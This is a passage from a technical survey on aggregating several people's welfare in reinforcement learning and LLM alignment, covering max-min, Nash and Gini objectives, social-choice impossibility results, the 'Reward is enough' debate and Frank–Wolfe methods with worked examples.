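| Countries, rank the answers | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| US groups, predict shares of answers | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| US groups, rank the answers | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

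Training on the minimum helped the worst group more than training on the average did when the task was to rank answers, but not when it was to predict shares. One likely reason is that training optimizes expected welfare, combining the groups' scores on each question, while the test measures the welfare of expected returns, averaging each group's score over all questions before taking the minimum.

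Srewa and colleagues report that the adaptive method improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging. The 28% comes from Gemma-2-2B ranking answers for countries, where the adaptive method scored 0.461 and averaging scored 0.359. But Gemma had scored 0.434 before any training, so the adaptive method raised its score by only 6%. The results have no error bars, and the same predictor supplies the groups' target answers in both training and testing.

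An earlier comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), also found that focusing on the minimum can leave the worst group with a lower score than a softer rule does. In one ordering task, the worst group scored 0.28 when the rule focused on the minimum and 0.31 under the softer rule, although the groups' scores were more equal in the first case (0.99 against 0.97 on a fairness index).

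*GTAlign* (2025) uses a Nash-type objective, the geometric mean of the user's and the language model's welfare scores, rather than one over groups of users. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a welfare objective at an earlier stage, to decide whose feedback to collect.

### What rankings leave out

A's ranking of all randomised policies still shows how large one of A's gains is relative to another, but not how much A has at stake compared with B. Harsanyi's theorem has the same limitation. If A is waiting for insulin and B for a snack, their rankings may be identical except that the two deliveries swap places. Any rule that uses only rankings and treats people alike will then treat the two deliveries alike.

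Rankings of a few fixed options lose even more information. Suppose 51 people value response x at 1 and y at 0.9, while 49 people value x at 0 and y at 1. A majority vote selects x, whose average value is 0.51, although y averages about 0.95. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies this kind of welfare loss through distortion, the worst-case ratio between the welfare of the best lottery over responses and that of the learned lottery.

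Inconsistency in people's choices can reveal some of the missing information about how strong their preferences are. If everyone in the example follows the Bradley–Terry model, the 51 people choose x only 52% of the time, the other 49 choose y 73% of the time, and y wins 60% of all comparisons. But this works only if the same difference in value makes everyone equally inconsistent. If the 51 people answer more carefully and choose x 73% of the time, x wins a narrow majority of comparisons, even though nobody's values have changed.

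Brodkey and colleagues reduce the loss by giving different groups different lotteries. Their algorithm needs only one comparison per user. Given enough data, it achieves the best distortion bound possible for a whole population within every group at once. If the members of a group share a favorite response, the distortion can approach 1, which means no loss. Groups can't be given different lotteries when everyone must share the same policy, as with the delivery robot.

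Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, having no dictator, and ranking each pair of options only by how people rank that pair. Sen showed that this remains impossible if people report numerical utilities without a common scale.

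The methods above avoid the problem by giving up the condition on pairs. Rescaling violates it in the broken-window example, Nash welfare violates it by comparing every policy with the baseline, and volume-based voting violates it because the result depends on the whole polytope. Suppose the robot can choose only a or b, so that max-quantile picks the fair coin. Adding a second, equally good route to A's door changes neither the parties' preferences nor the attainable returns, but more of the polytope then favors A, and the rule serves A 71% of the time.

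People may also misreport their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says that no reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates can ensure that voters never gain by lying, and Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of rules for choosing policies. They expect manipulation to be harder when the designer learns rewards from behaviour, because a person would have to act in a way that leads the designer to infer a false reward that benefits that person.

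## How far can one get with ordinary rewards anyway?

Apart from degenerate cases, no single Markov reward reproduces Nash, max-min or Gini welfare of expected returns. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) nevertheless hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a single reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that acts only to avoid hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. AlphaZero's reward in Go depended only on whether it won or lost, yet it learned openings, tactics and endgames without a separate objective for each.

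Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept this for some abilities, such as imitation and basic communication. They argue that other abilities involve trade-offs, such as persuading someone without losing their trust, and that an agent handles these better if it has several separate rewards. They also consider a single reward dangerous. Silver and colleagues suggest that even a reward for collecting round pebbles could lead an agent to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

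### Where the two sides disagree

Many of these claims are compatible. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis concerns the abilities an agent acquires while pursuing some reward, and they distinguish it in a footnote from the claim that rewards can represent every goal. A delivery robot trained on total deliveries might become excellent at navigation and conversation yet never visit B. The hypothesis could therefore be true despite the limits of weighted sums, and AlphaZero's success doesn't show that a designer can express max-min welfare as a reward.

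The evidence from biology is also weaker than it looks. Vamplew and colleagues argue that any account based on one objective is limited because the brain values food more when an animal is hungry. But a Markov reward can depend on the animal's state, including its hunger, so a single reward can be higher for food when the animal is hungry. They also acknowledge that evolution selects only for reproduction and yet produced animals with many drives, so an agent with one reward might develop several rewards of its own. They object that designing those rewards directly would be more practical.

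The two papers conflict over what a single reward can express. Silver and colleagues write that it can represent risk-averse preferences, and they treat multi-objective learning as a special case that a general solution would cover. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a reward vector with one entry.

Whether a reward can express an attitude to risk depends on whether it must be Markov. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a straight-line function of the other. So no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of another's. But Silver and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole history, so the reward at each step can be the increase in the square root of the running total. Such rewards can also express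 expected Nash welfare, but not Nash welfare of expected returns, which violates independence however much the agent remembers. Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right that a single reward is not fully general.

The argument about flexibility is more practical. A robot that has learned only the total number of deliveries can't distinguish a from b. If the designer later decides that B's deliveries count double, that robot has to learn again, while one that has learned both people's returns can switch to b at once. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to problems with one reward. In its example, a mining company may break its supply contracts to explore for more ore, but it doesn't know how much the damage to its reputation would cost. The agent learns one policy for each of several possible costs, and the managers choose among them.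 An agent with a single reward could adapt in a similar way if it also learned to predict who receives each delivery, which Silver and colleagues' account allows.

Separate rewards also make an agent easier to review after something goes wrong, because an overseer can see which trade-off it made and what would have happened under a different one. Vamplew and colleagues add that such an agent can notice an unfamiliar trade-off and ask for help. For example, a system running an automated factory may never have had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If a parrot gets loose there, the system could shut down until someone decides what to do. These design arguments are reasonable, but no experiments accompany them. Separate rewards don't supply an objective that the designer forgot, and an agent can pursue a badly chosen function of several rewards as relentlessly as it would pursue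 a single reward.

### Turning welfare into a changing reward

Ordinary learning algorithms can optimise many objectives that no fixed reward expresses, as long as the reward may change during training. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, show how to do this for any concave function of the occupancy measure, which includes concave welfare functions of expected returns. (Satinder Singh is an author of both this paper and *Reward is enough*.) The simplest version, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, repeats four steps:

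1. Find the expected returns of the average of all policies so far.
2. Give each party a weight equal to the slope of the welfare function with respect to that party's return.
3. Use any standard algorithm to find the best policy for this weighted sum.
4. Add the new policy to the average.

For Nash welfare in logarithmic form, each person's weight is one divided by their return. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a policy that picks a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1.

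| Policies averaged | Expected returns (A, B) | Weights (A, B) | Next policy | Nash welfare of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (1.11, 10) | b | 0.300 |
| 2 | (0.45, 0.55) | (2.22, 1.82) | a | 0.497 |
| 3 | (0.633, 0.367) | (1.58, 2.73) | b | 0.482 |
| 4 | (0.475, 0.525) | (2.11, 1.90) | a | 0.499 |
| 5 | (0.58, 0.42) | (1.72, 2.38) | b | 0.494 |

After $n$ policies, their average gives each person a return within $0.4/n$ of 0.5, so it approaches the fair coin. But the only best policy for each reward in the table is either always choosing a or always choosing b, and both policies have a Nash welfare of 0. In the limit the weights are (2, 2), under which a, b and the coin all tie. The designer therefore has to deploy the average, because the latest policy alone would always serve the same person.

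To follow the average, the robot can pick one of the past policies at random at the start of each run, or the designer can average the occupancy measures and convert the result into a stationary policy. Averaging the action probabilities in each state would generally give a different policy, as in the earlier example of staying or leaving.

Some variants need fewer rounds. The one Zahavy and colleagues call fully corrective chooses the best mixture of all the policies found so far instead of weighting them equally. In the example, it reaches the fair coin after one round by using the starting policy with probability 5/9 and b with probability 4/9.

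The general method is a game between two players. It relies on the fact that a concave function is the lowest of its tangent planes. For Nash welfare, this means

$$\sum_i \log J_i=\min_{w>0}\ \sum_i\big(w_iJ_i-\log w_i-1\big),$$

where the minimum is at $w_i=1/J_i$. A reward player chooses the weights to make the right-hand side as low as possible, and a policy player chooses a policy to make it as high as possible. With the weights held fixed, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Frank–Wolfe is the case in which the policy player solves each problem exactly and the reward player always uses the slopes at the current average.

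Zahavy and colleagues measure each player's regret, which is how much worse it does on average than the best fixed choice in hindsight. If both regrets shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds, the averaged policy's shortfall from the best welfare shrinks at the same rate. This result also holds for max-min and Gini welfare, which have no single slope where two returns are equal. In those cases, the reward player gradually shifts weight towards the people who are worse off.

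Both sides of the earlier dispute could cite this method as support. The learning algorithm receives one number at a time, but the reward player needs every party's return and the welfare function, so the method still has to track the objectives separately.

The method also works with shaping rewards, which designers often add to speed up learning. In an ordinary problem, these extra rewards don't change which policy is best, but Vamplew and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that shaping may change the best policy once a nonlinear function is applied to the total. Under the changing reward, each round is an ordinary problem, so shaping is safe, provided the designer leaves the shaping rewards out when measuring the parties' returns.

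### Objectives that the method doesn't reach

If the welfare function isn't concave, a mixture can be worse than every policy in it. For example, if only the better-served person counts, a and b each score 1, but a coin toss between them scores 0.5. Zahavy and colleagues can still run the game in such cases, but it only places the best achievable welfare between the averaged policy's score and an upper bound that may be much higher.

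Concave functions can also be too steep in places. If the robot starts with plain a, B's return is 0 and the weight on B is infinite. The convergence results assume bounded rewards, so the designer has to add a small constant to each return before taking logarithms.

The method also concerns expected returns only. Expected welfare calls instead for a fixed reward in the enlarged state with running totals described earlier.

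When A has strict priority over B, no welfare function exists whose slopes could supply the weights. The designer can instead solve two problems in turn, first maximising A's return and then maximising B's return subject to A's return staying at that maximum. Zahavy and colleagues extend their game to such constraints, with a reward player that can raise the weight on A whenever A's return is too low. Since the averaged policy only approaches the constraint, A's return may still end up slightly below its maximum.

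### How much experience does it take?

When the agent has to learn the environment, the number of samples the method needs depends on how it handles each new reward. Zahavy and colleagues show that solving every round almost exactly takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best welfare. Updating the policy only once per round reduces this to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Both results assume that the reward player has the exact frequency with which each policy visits each state. Estimating these frequencies from fresh runs every round brings the total back to $1/\varepsilon^3$. They conjecture that reusing old runs would restore $1/\varepsilon^2$.

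Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, credit a 2025 paper by Moreno and colleagues with reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs when the environment is small enough to list every state. The 2026 paper's algorithms work in larger environments, where a limited number of known features determine the transition probabilities. One algorithm collects new runs for every update and needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ of them, so halving the error takes 16 times as many runs. The other reuses old runs and needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many. Its guarantee also leaves a further error that depends on how flexible the agent's policies are.

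These guarantees don't directly cover Nash welfare in tasks with several steps. Lin and colleagues assume that the objective sums a separate score for each time step, whereas Nash welfare adds up each person's rewards over all the steps before taking the logarithm. They also assume that the reward for an action depends only on how often the agent takes that action and perhaps a few others, but under Nash welfare it depends on everything that contributes to a person's return. A similar guarantee for Nash welfare still seems achievable, because the agent needs to estimate only one return per person, which it can do by averaging runs, while Lin and colleagues have to estimate how often the agent takes every action in every state.

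Learning from recorded runs has received less attention. *FairDICE* (2025) describes the direct optimisation of nonlinear objectives from such data as largely unexplored, and AETDICE, discussed earlier, is one of the few methods published since.

### What does a fixed weighted sum lose?

A designer may prefer to keep one set of weights. Skalse and Abate leave open whether there is a bound on the worst-case loss from approximating a multi-objective problem with a single reward. There seems to be no published general answer, but some cases are easy to work out.

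The loss depends on how the agent breaks ties. In the delivery example, plain a and the fair coin are both optimal under weights of (1, 1). If no return is negative and the designer maximises the total, the earlier bounds on Gini welfare imply that even the worst of the tied policies achieves at least a fraction $nw_n$ of the best Gini welfare, where $w_n$ is the smallest Gini weight. A similar argument works for the generalized means that correspond to alpha-fair objectives.

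| Welfare function | Guaranteed fraction of the best welfare | With two people |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Gini | $nw_n$ | 0.5 for weights of (0.75, 0.25) |
| Generalized mean with α below 1 | $n^{-\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ | 0.5 at α = 0.5, 0.002 at α = 0.9 |
| Nash, generalized means with α above 1, and max-min | 0 | 0 |

No other fixed weights can guarantee more. If each option gives 1 to one of $n$ people and nothing to the others, any weights make one of these options optimal, while choosing uniformly at random would give everyone $1/n$ in expectation. The loss then equals the maximum given in the table. For example, with two people and Gini weights of (0.75, 0.25), choosing option a scores 0.25, while tossing a fair coin between the two options scores 0.5.

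Researchers have also studied how well weighted sums can approximate a whole Pareto front when the designer can vary the weights. *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019) gives an efficient algorithm for problems that minimise costs, which are easier to bound than rewards. Suppose some policy takes two hours of A's time and three of B's. With weights of 1/2 and 1/3, its weighted total is 2, so the policy with the lowest total takes at most four hours of A's time and six of B's. The same approach fails for rewards. Weights based on option c, which has returns of (0.4, 0.4), select a or b, either of which gives one person nothing.

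Even without a useful general bound, a designer can check a particular policy. Let $J$ be its expected returns, all positive, and let $J'$ be those of any other policy. Because a geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary average,

$$\Big(\prod_i \frac{J'_i}{J_i}\Big)^{1/n}\le\ \frac1n\sum_i\frac{J'_i}{J_i}.$$

The left side is the ratio of the two policies' Nash welfare. The designer can find the maximum of the right side by solving one more ordinary problem, with weights of $1/J_i$. For the average of five policies in the earlier table, this maximum is 1.19, so no policy can have a Nash welfare more than 19% higher, and the true gap is 1.3%.
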